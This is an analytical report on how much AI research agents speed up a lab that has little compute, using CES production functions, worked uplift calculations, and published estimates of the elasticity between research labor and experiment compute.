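# Does scarce compute limit what a lab gains from access to AI research agents?

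## What AI research needs, and what access to a model supplies

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Its two main inputs are cognitive labor and computing power, or compute. Cognitive labor means having ideas, designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results. Compute comes from specialized chips, and researchers need it because they can't judge most ideas about AI on paper. Until recently people supplied all of the labor, but research agents, AI systems that write code, design experiments and read results, now supply a growing part of it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that leading AI companies already use their own best models to build better ones, often before the public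 can use those models.

An agent is software, so a company in one country can rent it to a company in another within minutes, but chips are physical goods that a lab cannot download. How much faster does a lab's research go if it gets excellent agents but has few chips?

### One idea, from proposal to training run

Muon, a method for training neural networks with less compute, is a good example because its developers published most of the stages. A network learns by adjusting its weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does, after each batch of training text. The optimizer is the rule for making those adjustments, and the standard one was AdamW. Muon evens out the strength of each adjustment across many directions, so that the network learns along more than a few of them.

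Having that idea and turning it into code took labor but almost no compute. (If an agent writes the code, that labor uses compute too.) Jordan, Jin and colleagues released the code in *Muon* (2024), along with a comparison against AdamW and two other optimizers on a tiny model of 124 million parameters. According to varunneal, who blogs about optimizers, Muon came out of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, when the record was 45 minutes. A test that short uses little compute, and people's time limits how fast the work goes. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of five interviews, researchers from leading AI companies said that coding time usually limits small experiments.

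In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese lab Moonshot AI tested Muon on larger models and found that its advantage shrank as models grew. Some weights kept growing until the number format used by the chips could no longer represent them precisely. The team added weight decay, a standard method that pulls weights back toward zero. They then trained an 800-million-parameter model with AdamW, with plain Muon and with the corrected Muon, which performed best. In further runs, corrected Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training compute, and the team used it to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model.

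Moonshot adopted the method at full size in Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Kimi's announcement of the model reported a new problem during scaling: certain internal values exploded and made training unstable. Existing remedies fell short, so the team devised another correction, and the final training run finished without any spikes.

The table gives a rough idea of the compute behind each stage.

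| Stage | Parameters in use per word-piece | Training text | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run testing the weight-decay fix | 800 million | 100 billion word-pieces | about 500 | about $1,000 |
| Moonlight | 3 billion of 16 billion | 5.7 trillion | about 100,000 | about $200,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion of 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | about 3 million | about $7 million |

These estimates rest on a common rule of thumb (six arithmetic operations per parameter in use per word-piece) and on mid-range values for chip efficiency and rental price from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Any of them could be off by a factor of two or more. The ratios between runs are more reliable. Moonlight took about 200 times the compute of the 800-million-parameter run, and Kimi K2 took about 30 times the compute of Moonlight. Labor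 did not grow nearly as fast, but someone still had to diagnose each fault and invent the repair.

*No Second Run* (2026), a technical report from SII and Xinxu AI, describes research of this kind as a cycle of four steps: propose, run, measure and update. Running mainly takes compute, and the other three steps mainly take labor. For a full pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text, the cycle hardly repeats, because one run takes months and hundreds of thousands of chip-hours and most projects can do only one.

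### Three uses for the same chips

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that "compute" most often means the chips used to train a finished model, but this report needs to distinguish three kinds. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, as in the 800-million-parameter runs above. Final-training compute is used for the run that produces the model a lab releases. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, excludes from this category the "derisking runs" that prepare for that final run. Inference compute runs models after training, whether they are answering customers or working as research agents.

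Final training accounts for the smaller part of what labs spend on research and development. Denain and Wu estimate that it took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% at MiniMax (of $141 million) and 12.3% at Z.ai (of $216 million). That leaves about $4.5 billion for everything else at OpenAI, roughly 40 times the $110 million at MiniMax and 24 times the $190 million at Z.ai, over slightly different twelve-month periods. Not all of this remainder went to experiments, since it also covers generating synthetic training data and training models that were never released, and chips used for research are idle more of the time. Still, a shortage of chips mostly limits what a lab can try out.

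The same chips can serve any of the three uses, so running agents leaves a lab less compute for experiments, unless the agents run on someone else's chips. How labs split their chips between agents and experiments is largely unknown. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, who similarly separate experimental, inference and training compute in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), looked for figures on how much inference compute labs devote to research and found none. The compute a lab can use may also differ from what it owns, since it can rent chips or lease out its own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute that developers use, because some of them rent most of it from other companies.

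### Access without the weights

Kimi K2 also illustrates the two ways to get access to a model. Anyone can download its weights and run them on their own machines, or send requests to Moonshot's servers. Someone who has the weights can copy the model, retrain it and keep it permanently, but needs chips to run it. A customer who only sends requests doesn't need those chips but can't copy or retrain the model, and the company running it can limit the number of requests, keep records, refuse certain work or end the service.

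This report concerns the second arrangement. The provider is the company or state that runs a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) and grants access to it. The recipient is the company or state that uses the model without holding its weights. Access mostly gives the recipient labor, and it doesn't include chips for experiments.

Access to a model supplies training data as well as labor, because a recipient can record the model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. A provider can restrict distillation and watch for it, but an assessor should consider this risk separately from the one that concerns research labor.

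Commercial rivalry is one reason a provider would care what the recipient does with its agents. Toner and colleagues give another, which also applies to governments: faster AI progress leaves people less time to notice and respond to dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping someone make a biological weapon. The concern is greatest in an access-for-restraint agreement, where the recipient gets model access in return for limits on its own AI development. If access doubles the pace of the recipient's own research, the provider has given it much of the progress the limits were meant to prevent. If access barely helps that research, the provider can be generous, and the recipient's hospitals, schools and software firms can use a frontier model with little risk to the agreement.

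### Complements and substitutes

Whether extra labor helps a lab with few chips depends on how easily labor can replace compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one easily makes up for less of the other, and complements when each is of limited use without the other. In a bakery, a mixing machine and a baker who kneads by hand are substitutes, because the owner can hire another baker if the machine breaks. Bakers and the oven are complements. With one oven, a second baker may help a lot and a third a little, but a tenth would mostly add dough that has to wait for the oven.

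But bakers can also get more bread out of the same oven by fitting the loaves in more tightly, burning fewer batches and not heating the oven when it's empty. Ten careful bakers might bake a good deal more than two careless ones, although the size of the oven still limits how much they can bake. So inputs can be stronger or weaker complements, and economists express the degree as a single number in a formula.

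That number is uncertain for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that labor and compute could be either substitutes or complements, since researchers can avoid running some experiments by choosing and designing them carefully. They used data on AI companies to try to estimate how well one substitutes for the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

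### Two rival answers

Some expect a lab with few chips to gain little from AI research agents. They argue that machine learning is an empirical field, so past a certain point more agents don't help if their experiments have to wait for chips. One researcher Forethought interviewed already had a backlog of tasks waiting to run, which more agents would lengthen. Small tests only partly solve this, because some methods work at large scale and fail at small scale, and others do the reverse. The Muon optimizer needed one fix when it was scaled up from toy models and another on the way to a trillion parameters. A lab without enough chips for those larger runs would have missed both problems, or found them halfway through the only large run it could do. Ideas also get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, so a fixed stock of chips yields less progress over time even if the agents use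 it perfectly.

The other camp thinks informative experiments are the scarce resource, and that labor can produce more of them from the same chips. Agents can catch a subtle bug before it wastes a week of compute, stop a hopeless run early, and spend far longer than a person would on deciding which test to run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that algorithms become more efficient, so the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of capability. Muon, for example, matches AdamW with 52% of the compute, which is nearly the same as doubling a lab's chips for that kind of training. The record in the speed contest where Muon began has since fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2, according to varunneal, so the same chips can now run about twenty such tests in the time one used to take.

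*No Second Run* describes a project in which agents had plenty to do even during the full-size training run, where compute should be the tightest constraint. A new team trained a 30-billion-parameter model in three months, after two shorter pilot runs. In about a month, agents traced five faults that spanned data, training recipe and infrastructure. They also helped build the systems that prepared the training text. After the same amount of training, the average score on 22 tests was 47.78 in the initial pilot and 56.83 in the main run. The team changed many things at once and had no comparison group without agents, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the agents caused.

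A recipient is usually also behind the frontier, which may help it. Denain and Wu suggest that a lagging lab can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip much of the costly exploration. Muon spread this way, and Z.ai's GLM 4.5 also used it. If following takes fewer experiments than leading, a shortage of chips hurts a follower less than the spending gap implies. The spending data are mixed on this, since MiniMax puts a larger share of its compute into final training than OpenAI does, as a lab that skipped the exploration would, but Z.ai's share looks much like OpenAI's.

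Much of the dispute is about near-frontier experiments, which are a substantial fraction of the size of the largest training runs. If progress depends on them, small tests that use less compute do not help much. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is reasonable evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. It is weaker evidence that a recipient with a fixed stock of chips could make rapid progress, because the world's total compute grew quickly throughout the decade, so there was no period of rapid progress with constant compute.

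The five interviewed researchers were asked to imagine their companies with 900 times as much cognitive labor but with compute growing only at its usual rate. Their guesses for the overall speedup ranged from 2 to 20 times. People on either side of the debate can cite this range, since a 20-fold speedup is large but far smaller than the 900-fold increase in labor. The interviews date from March 2024, before agents could do much real research, and Forethought found the researchers through its own contacts, so the range is more useful as a record of informed disagreement than as a forecast.

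### What an assessor has to find out

Anyone judging a particular case needs answers to the following questions. The order matters, since the later ones need numbers from the earlier ones.

1. How far can labor replace experiment compute in AI research, and how much does research output rise today when a lab gets more chips?
2. How much research labor do the agents really add, given the tasks they still do badly, and how much more can they help a lab learn from each hour of chip time?
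3. Whose chips run the agents? If the recipient has to run them, they compete with its experiments.
4. What could the recipient do without the deal? It may already have decent agents of its own or open-weight models, and only the improvement over those counts as a gain from access.
5. Do the gains feed on themselves while compute stays fixed, with better algorithms making the next round of research faster, or do they run down?
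6. How long will the recipient be short of compute?
7. Which limits on compute could the two sides write into an agreement and then check?

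## How to calculate the gain from extra research labor when compute is fixed

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Most of the work on compute bottlenecks uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is research output, K is experiment compute, and L is cognitive labor from people and agents combined. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily compute and labor can replace each other. Doubling both K and L doubles F for any α and ρ.

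Few people have an intuition for ρ, so economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* explains σ by how a lab responds to prices. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, the lab ends up with 41% more compute per researcher when σ is 0.5, and four times as much when σ is 2. Labor and compute are complements when σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative, and substitutes when σ is above 1.

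At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula can't be used as written, because it would divide by zero. But as ρ gets close to zero, the formula gets close to a simpler one, the Cobb-Douglas function:

F = K^α L^(1−α)

Here every doubling of labor raises output by the same percentage, which is 52% when α is 0.4.

At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as in a bakery where every baker needs an oven. In suitable units, F is the smaller of K and L, so extra labor adds nothing if compute is already the smaller.

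### From output to uplift

Research output has no natural unit, and α depends on whether we measure compute in chip-hours or chip-years. Comparing the same lab with and without agents removes both problems. Suppose the agents multiply the lab's effective labor by m, the labor multiplier, and leave its experiment compute unchanged, as they would if they ran on someone else's chips.

1. Without agents, F₀^ρ = αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ.
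2. With agents, F₁^ρ = αK^ρ + (1−α)(mL)^ρ.
3. Let s be compute's part of the first sum, so that s = αK^ρ / F₀^ρ. Labor's part is 1−s.
4. Dividing the second line by the first gives (F₁/F₀)^ρ = s + (1−s)m^ρ.

The ratio F₁/F₀ is the uplift, U, which is research output with the agents divided by research output without them:

U = [s + (1−s)m^ρ]^(1/ρ)

An assessor therefore needs only s, m and ρ to calculate U. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula becomes U = m^(1−s). With fixed proportions and scarce compute, U is 1, so extra labor produces no gain.

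The compute share, s, is the percentage by which research output rises when experiment compute rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab chooses its inputs to minimize costs, each input's share of spending equals its share in the formula. If the last dollar spent on chips produced more research than the last dollar spent on salaries, the lab would move money into chips until the two returns were equal. So a cost-minimizing lab that spends 40% of its research budget on experiment compute has an s of about 0.4.

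In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson used data on 136 computer vision models to estimate how strongly progress responded to compute and to the skill of the research team. From these estimates, they concluded that a cost-minimizing lab in that field would spend between 29% and 44% of its research budget on compute. The models were small by today's standards, but the range makes 0.4 a reasonable value for an example.

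A lab's budget is a poor guide to s when the lab can't buy all the chips it wants at the going price. Such a lab spends less on compute than it would choose to, so compute's share of its spending understates s. It is safer to start with the spending share of a lab that can buy freely and convert it to a value for the constrained lab, using the additional formula below.

### The ceiling

When ρ is negative, m^ρ shrinks as labor grows. With ρ at −0.4 it is 0.57 for four times the labor, 0.16 for a hundred times and 0.004 for a million times. Labor's part of the sum fades away, and what remains is the ceiling, the highest uplift that unlimited labor could give while compute stays fixed:

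Ceiling = s^(1/ρ)

Forethought calculated ceilings for the case where 1% more compute and 1% more labor help equally (s = 0.5). The table adds the uplift from smaller amounts of labor.

| ρ | σ | Uplift with 4 times the labor | Uplift with 100 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.78 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.82 | 3.9 | about 5.7 |
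| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.91 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.95 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10 | none |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ, but ρ has little effect on the uplift from quadrupling labor. The ceiling is finite when ρ is −0.5 and there is none when ρ is 0, yet the uplifts from four times the labor are only about 12% apart. At that scale, s matters more. With ρ at −0.4 and m at 4, lowering s from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the uplift from 1.6 to 2.4.

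The difference between a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of 0 already matters when labor grows a thousandfold. With s at 0.5, the uplift is about 10 if ρ is −0.2 and about 32 if ρ is 0. Forethought, by contrast, treats values in this range as giving similar predictions until labor has grown about 100,000-fold.

There are good reasons not to take the ceiling literally. Forethought notes that economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, so a ceiling extrapolates far beyond the data. It also gives a toy example in which an unlimited number of minds do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and replace the chips altogether, so a hard ceiling has to be wrong. No lab will do that, but the example shows that the formula describes how fast the returns to labor fade over some range, and that its behavior at infinity is a mathematical convenience.

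The ceiling also depends on the lab being unable to buy more chips. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a nearly identical formula with σ−1 as the exponent instead of ρ. That formula describes a researcher whose coding gets faster and who can spend the saved hours on other work. It also fits a lab that can use money saved on labor to buy chips. With both s and σ at 0.5, the formula's ceiling is 4, twice the value in the table. A lab under a strict chip limit can't turn labor savings into more chips, so the exponent should be ρ. Both versions are called CES, so it's easy to copy a figure from one into the other by mistake.

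### How scarcity changes the gain

Two labs doing the same kind of research can have different compute shares. Dividing compute's part of the sum by labor's part gives the odds of s:

s/(1−s) = [α/(1−α)] × (K/L)^ρ

Besiroglu and colleagues give an equivalent expression for compute's share of spending, s. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so having less compute per researcher raises s and lowers the uplift from the same agents. If σ is 1, the exponent is zero and scarcity doesn't affect the uplift. If σ is above 1, a lab with little compute per researcher gets a higher uplift than a lab with plenty, because it already relies mostly on labor and labor substitutes well for compute.

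For a worked example, take a ρ of −0.4 and agents that quadruple effective labor. The provider has an s of 0.4. Since 4^(−0.4) is 0.574, its uplift is

U = [0.4 + 0.6 × 0.574]^(−2.5) ≈ 2.1

and its ceiling is 0.4^(−2.5), or about 9.9.

A second lab has a tenth of the compute per researcher. The provider's odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. A tenfold drop in K/L multiplies them by 10^0.4, which is about 2.5, so the second lab's odds are 1.67 and its s is about 0.63. Its uplift is

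U = [0.63 + 0.37 × 0.574]^(−2.5) ≈ 1.5

and its ceiling is about 3.2. The agents are equally good in both labs, but they raise research output by 109% in the first and by 54% in the second.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of σ, starting each time from a provider with an s of 0.4.

| σ | ρ | Provider's uplift | Poorer lab's s | Poorer lab's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.1 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
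| 1 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.17 | 3.3 |

So the argument for giving a lab generous access because it has few chips depends on σ being below 1. The next section covers the evidence on how far below 1 it is.

The calculation uses compute per researcher rather than a lab's total stock of chips, so a small lab counts as short of compute only if it has fewer chips per researcher than a larger lab. MiniMax spent about a fortieth of what OpenAI did on compute outside final training. If it also had a fortieth of the research staff and faced the same prices, the formula would give both companies the same s and the same uplift.

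The conversion also assumes that both labs have the same α, meaning they do the same kind of research. If a follower can skip some of the leaders' exploration, its α is lower and the conversion overstates its s.

### What an extra chip is worth

The uplift measures the total gain from agents. Another useful quantity is the marginal product of compute, the extra research output from one more unit of experiment compute. Differentiating F with respect to K gives

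α × K^(ρ−1) × F^(1−ρ) = α(F/K)^(1−ρ)

Agents multiply F by U and leave α and K unchanged, which multiplies the marginal product of compute by U^(1−ρ). For the poorer lab in the example, that factor is 1.54^1.4, or about 1.8, so an extra chip adds about 80% more research with the agents than it would without them. For the provider, the factor is about 2.8.

The agents also increase the gain from a larger compute purchase. If the poorer lab doubled its experiment compute without agents, it would add research equal to 51% of its original output. With the agents, the same purchase would add 99%.

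The two rival answers about labs with few chips can therefore both be right, because one concerns total output and the other concerns what an additional chip contributes. The agents raise the output of the lab with fewer chips by about half, and no amount of further labor could raise it to much more than three times the original level. That agrees with people who expect scarce compute to limit the gain. But the lab gets this increase from the chips it already has, and each chip it adds now produces more research than it would have before, which agrees with people who say that labor makes compute go further.

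The formula treats agents only as labor. If they also help the lab learn more from each hour of chip time, part of their effect is like an increase in K, and the ceiling in the example no longer holds.

The marginal result points to a potential problem for an access-for-restraint agreement, because access gives the recipient more reason to get chips, whether it buys, rents or smuggles them. A purchase that wasn't worth the price or the risk before the deal may well be worth it afterwards. So an estimate based on the recipient's current chips can be correct on the day of signing and too low a year later, even if the agents have not improved.

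### Common mistakes

The most common error is to treat the labor multiplier as the uplift. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that its technical staff put their productivity gain from the model at around fourfold. But it estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, because promising ideas still need compute to be tested at scale. Using 4 as U would therefore give at least twice the effect that Anthropic estimated.

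Four may also be too high for m, because "productivity" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes four:

- how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be equally productive;
- how many times more staff the company would need, without AI, to be equally productive;
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI;
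- what fraction of the work AI does.

Redwood Research considers a multiplier of the first kind much more valuable than the same multiplier of the second, since ten people often can't do in one day what one person does in ten days. Work that nobody would have bothered with before can inflate the third. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. The formula has only one L, so whoever supplies m has to choose one unit of labor and use it consistently. Redwood Research's guess for the first measure was about 1.55, well below the surveyed 4.

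Counting agents is a similar error. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies a CES formula to the separate tasks that make up research, some of which only people can do. It leaves out experiment compute, so its ceiling is a limit on m. With its σ of 0.61 between tasks, agents that can do half of the tasks could raise effective labor at most about sixfold, however many a lab runs. With that limit, the poorer lab in the example gets an uplift of at most about 1.7, compared with 3.2 if labor were unlimited. If agents can do 90% of the tasks, the limit on m rises to more than 350, and compute becomes almost the only constraint.

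Proportional gains can also obscure large differences in absolute gains. If the two labs in the example have the same number of researchers and the provider's output without agents is set at 100, the poorer lab's is about 31.

| | Without agents | With agents | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 100 | 209 | 988 |
| Poorer lab | 31 | 47 | 99 |

The agents add 109 units of research at the provider and 17 at the poorer lab. Even with unlimited labor, the poorer lab would produce slightly less research than the provider did without agents. This is because the highest possible output is proportional to K when ρ is negative, so a lab with a tenth of the provider's chips has a tenth of its maximum output.

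If the assessor wants to know which lab leads, the absolute figures matter, and they show the gap widening when both labs have the agents. If an agreement limits the recipient's own development, the relative uplift matters, because the drafters presumably had some pace of research in mind. An uplift of 1.5 means the recipient will exceed that pace by half, however far behind the other lab it remains.

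When research output rises, the pace at which models improve rises by less. Redwood Research makes a rough conversion using a Cobb-Douglas formula with a labor exponent of 0.55, under which four times the labor gives about 2.15 times the research output. It then assumes that research on better algorithms accounts for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs, which agents don't accelerate, account for the other third. On those assumptions, overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. With the same exponent, Kwa calculates that a lab needs 3.52 times the labor to double its research output, and Redwood Research calculates that it needs about 5.3 times to double overall progress. Anthropic estimates that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, or a gain of around 40 times. Redwood Research doubts that figure, but Anthropic's method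 is private, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

The one-third discount doesn't automatically apply to a recipient, because it assumes that training runs keep growing at their usual rate. If the recipient's training compute has stopped growing, all of its progress comes from research, so a 1.5-fold uplift in research also speeds up overall progress 1.5-fold, although from a slower baseline rate.

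Another discount may apply to both labs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* allows that doubling research effort, F, may less than double the rate of discovery, because parallel projects duplicate one another. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates for computer vision suggest that this effect could be large. Their pooled figures imply that doubling both compute and research skill would make progress only about 1.35 to 1.4 times as fast. If the same held for a recipient with an uplift of 1.5, its algorithms would improve only about 20% faster.

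Even if algorithms progress faster, that may not improve everything a model does. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and the narrow ones could advance quickly while the broad ones lag. A provider worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons needs to know how the recipient's models are improving at those tasks, and U does not measure that.

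## How to choose the elasticity from the evidence

Economists can't observe σ directly, so they infer it from how buyers change their mix of inputs when prices change, or from how output changes when the mix does. AI companies publish little of the data needed for either method, and the best-known attempt to estimate σ for AI research produced one estimate below 1 and one above 1.

### What labs bought as compute got cheaper

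In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 data points on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Each data point is one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu counted only people as labor because AI did little research work in those years.

If a lab always chooses the cheapest mix of compute and labor for the research it wants to do, the CES formula implies

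ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the yearly cost of an employee and r is the price of a unit of computation. Plotting the logarithm of compute per employee against the logarithm of w/r should give a straight line with slope σ. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line with a separate constant for each company, so the slope reflects changes within each company over time rather than fixed differences between companies such as DeepMind and DeepSeek.

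When staff became 1% more expensive relative to compute, labs used about 2.58% more compute per employee (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and staff strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which researchers need near-frontier experiments and not just compute. The number of those a lab can run depends on its research compute divided by T, the compute in a frontier training run. As models grow, the same chips pay for fewer of them. The equation gains a term:

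ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1−σ) × ln(T) + constant

With training compute included, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labor and frontier experiments work only in fixed proportions.

The two models imply different elasticities for the same history. Over the decade, computation became much cheaper relative to staff, but frontier training runs grew so fast that a single frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Meanwhile, staff took up a shrinking share of labs' research spending. If the input is compute, labs shifted spending toward something that was getting cheaper, which suggests that compute and staff are substitutes. If the input is frontier experiments, the shift was toward something that was getting more expensive, which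 suggests that experiments and staff are complements.

### How far to trust the two results

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions on parts of the data and with other methods.

| Version | Data points | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
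| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wages predicted from local pay | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The last version deals with a possible confounder. If researchers learn to make better use of compute, labs may both pay them more and use more compute, which would look like substitution even if there were none. General pay levels for skilled workers nearby shouldn't rise for this reason.

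The paper describes the pattern as similar throughout, but with the alternative compute prices the raw estimate is 0.89, which implies that compute and labor are slightly complementary. So even the finding that raw compute and labor are substitutes depends on the choice of compute prices.

The inputs are rough. The headcounts include operations and product staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the authors had to guess which chips each company used in some years. When they simulated errors of the size they thought likely, the standard errors grew to 0.66 for the raw model and 0.42 for the frontier model. With a standard error of 0.42, σ in the frontier model could be as high as about 0.7.

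Research compute is the weakest variable, because nobody had a data series for it. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that 1:3 ratio to every company in every year. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in the same year imply a very different ratio, about nine dollars of other R&D compute for each dollar of final training, probably because the two sources draw the line between training and research in different places. The level of the ratio doesn't affect the slope, but a change in the ratio over time would. If research compute grew faster than training compute, both estimates are likely to be too low, and if it grew more slowly, they are likely to be too high.

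A constant ratio is a bigger problem for the frontier model. The left side of the equation becomes training compute divided by three times the headcount, and training compute is also a control on the right, so only headcount is left to vary. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that labs with a given amount of training compute had about as many employees when labor was relatively expensive as when it was cheap. This describes hiring in a booming industry and is very little evidence about whether researchers can make do with fewer experiments. The authors warn that the estimate could be badly wrong, because they in effect assumed that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

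It also undermines their main argument for preferring the frontier model. They argue that if the raw model were right, adding training compute shouldn't change the estimate of σ. But with a constant ratio, training compute is part of what the regression is meant to explain, so adding it would probably change the estimate even if the raw model were right.

The authors said when they first published the work that they would choose the frontier model if they had to pick one, though not with much confidence. In later replies to readers, they conceded some points about both models. One reader calculated that their data implied OpenAI had spent about $30 million on research compute, when the true figure for 2024 was around $1 billion. The authors answered that such an error leaves σ unchanged as long as it is unrelated to prices, but agreed that it should make everyone less certain. They also accepted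 that hiring quickly is costly and that large buyers of chips get discounts, so the prices in the regression may not be the ones labs faced.

The most consequential reply was that better algorithms let a chip-hour accomplish more, which the authors agreed they had left out of the raw model. Chip prices therefore understate how fast useful compute became cheaper, and chip counts understate how fast useful compute per employee grew. Correcting the price and the quantity by the same amount moves the slope toward 1. If better algorithms made compute cheaper relative to staff by as much as all the changes in wages and chip prices did, the slope would be about 1.8 instead of 2.58.

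The estimate of 2.58 is probably too high, and the estimate of −0.10 comes from a regression that is very unlikely to have measured what it was meant to. An assessor therefore shouldn't average the two or treat them as the ends of a range.

### Estimates from factories, offices and computer vision

Forecasters have also borrowed estimates from industries with better records. Epoch AI did this when it argued that a shortage of compute would keep better software alone from accelerating AI research very far. It wrote that it knew of no good estimate for AI research and gave the example of US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated a σ of 0.7 between labor and capital. Forethought quotes this passage and converts the figure to a ρ of −0.4, which implies a ceiling of about 6 if compute and labor are weighted equally. It adds that economists' estimates of ρ reportedly range from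 −1.2 to −0.15, or a σ of 0.45 to 0.87.

Manufacturing is a questionable guide to AI research. Forethought contrasts AI research with a washing-machine factory, which has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment and gains much less from optimizing every step of its work. The elasticity also depends on the kind of capital. *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* (Jerbashian, 2026) used a panel of European countries and found that traditional capital was a complement to labor, as in the manufacturing study, but that computing and communications equipment and intellectual property, taken together, were substitutes for labor.

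Neither study measures how easily experiment compute substitutes for research labor, which is the relationship that matters here. Jerbashian's European result covers computing equipment, which includes chips, but much of that equipment replaces workers by doing their tasks. Chips that run research agents do the same, and in this model they count as labor. Experiment compute tests what researchers propose, so a lab with more proposals usually wants more of it. Jerbashian's result mainly shows that 0.7 isn't a general fact about capital.

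Besiroglu and colleagues come closer, because their 136 computer vision models are products of AI research. They tested whether teams with a lopsided mix of inputs, such as a lot of compute and little skill, made less progress than a Cobb-Douglas formula predicts, as they should if compute and skill are complements. These teams fell short little or not at all. Across 10,000 random resamplings of the data, the estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1, and they were slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

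This is the best direct evidence for a σ near 1, but it has a major limitation here. The data include the compute each team used to train its published model, but not the compute it used for earlier experiments. The result therefore suggests that a skilled team can achieve the same improvement with a smaller training run, but it doesn't show whether the team also needs fewer experiments. The method also approximates the CES formula around σ = 1, so it is unreliable for values far from 1 and provides little evidence about ceilings.

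### Forethought's case for a higher value

Forethought argues that compute limits AI research less than the borrowed figures imply. Several of its objections are good, but some matter less for an access agreement than for the runaway acceleration Forethought was writing about.

Estimates of the elasticity (σ) are higher over longer periods. Most studies look at how output changes within a year or so of a change in labor, but over decades economies behave roughly as if σ were 1. Forethought cites the economist Chad Jones's explanation that extra workers at first crowd around the existing machines, and firms later invent ways of working that suit the new mix. Agents might complete that reorganization in days or weeks. Similarly, labs with vast amounts of labor could switch to research that needs less compute. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI research,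 leaves this possibility out, though one of its developers thinks it could speed up progress.

But capital also grew over those decades, so the long-run data don't show what new methods can do with a fixed stock of machines. A lab also needs experiments to find out which low-compute methods work. The objection justifies a higher σ for an agreement that lasts several years than for one that lasts six months, but we can't infer from it how much higher.

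Forethought objects that the formula extrapolates far beyond the data. This is a serious problem for any claim about ceilings. It is a smaller problem for a recipient whose agents quadruple its effective labor, because that is only one doubling beyond the usual data. However, adjusting for a tenfold shortage of chips takes the formula further beyond the data.

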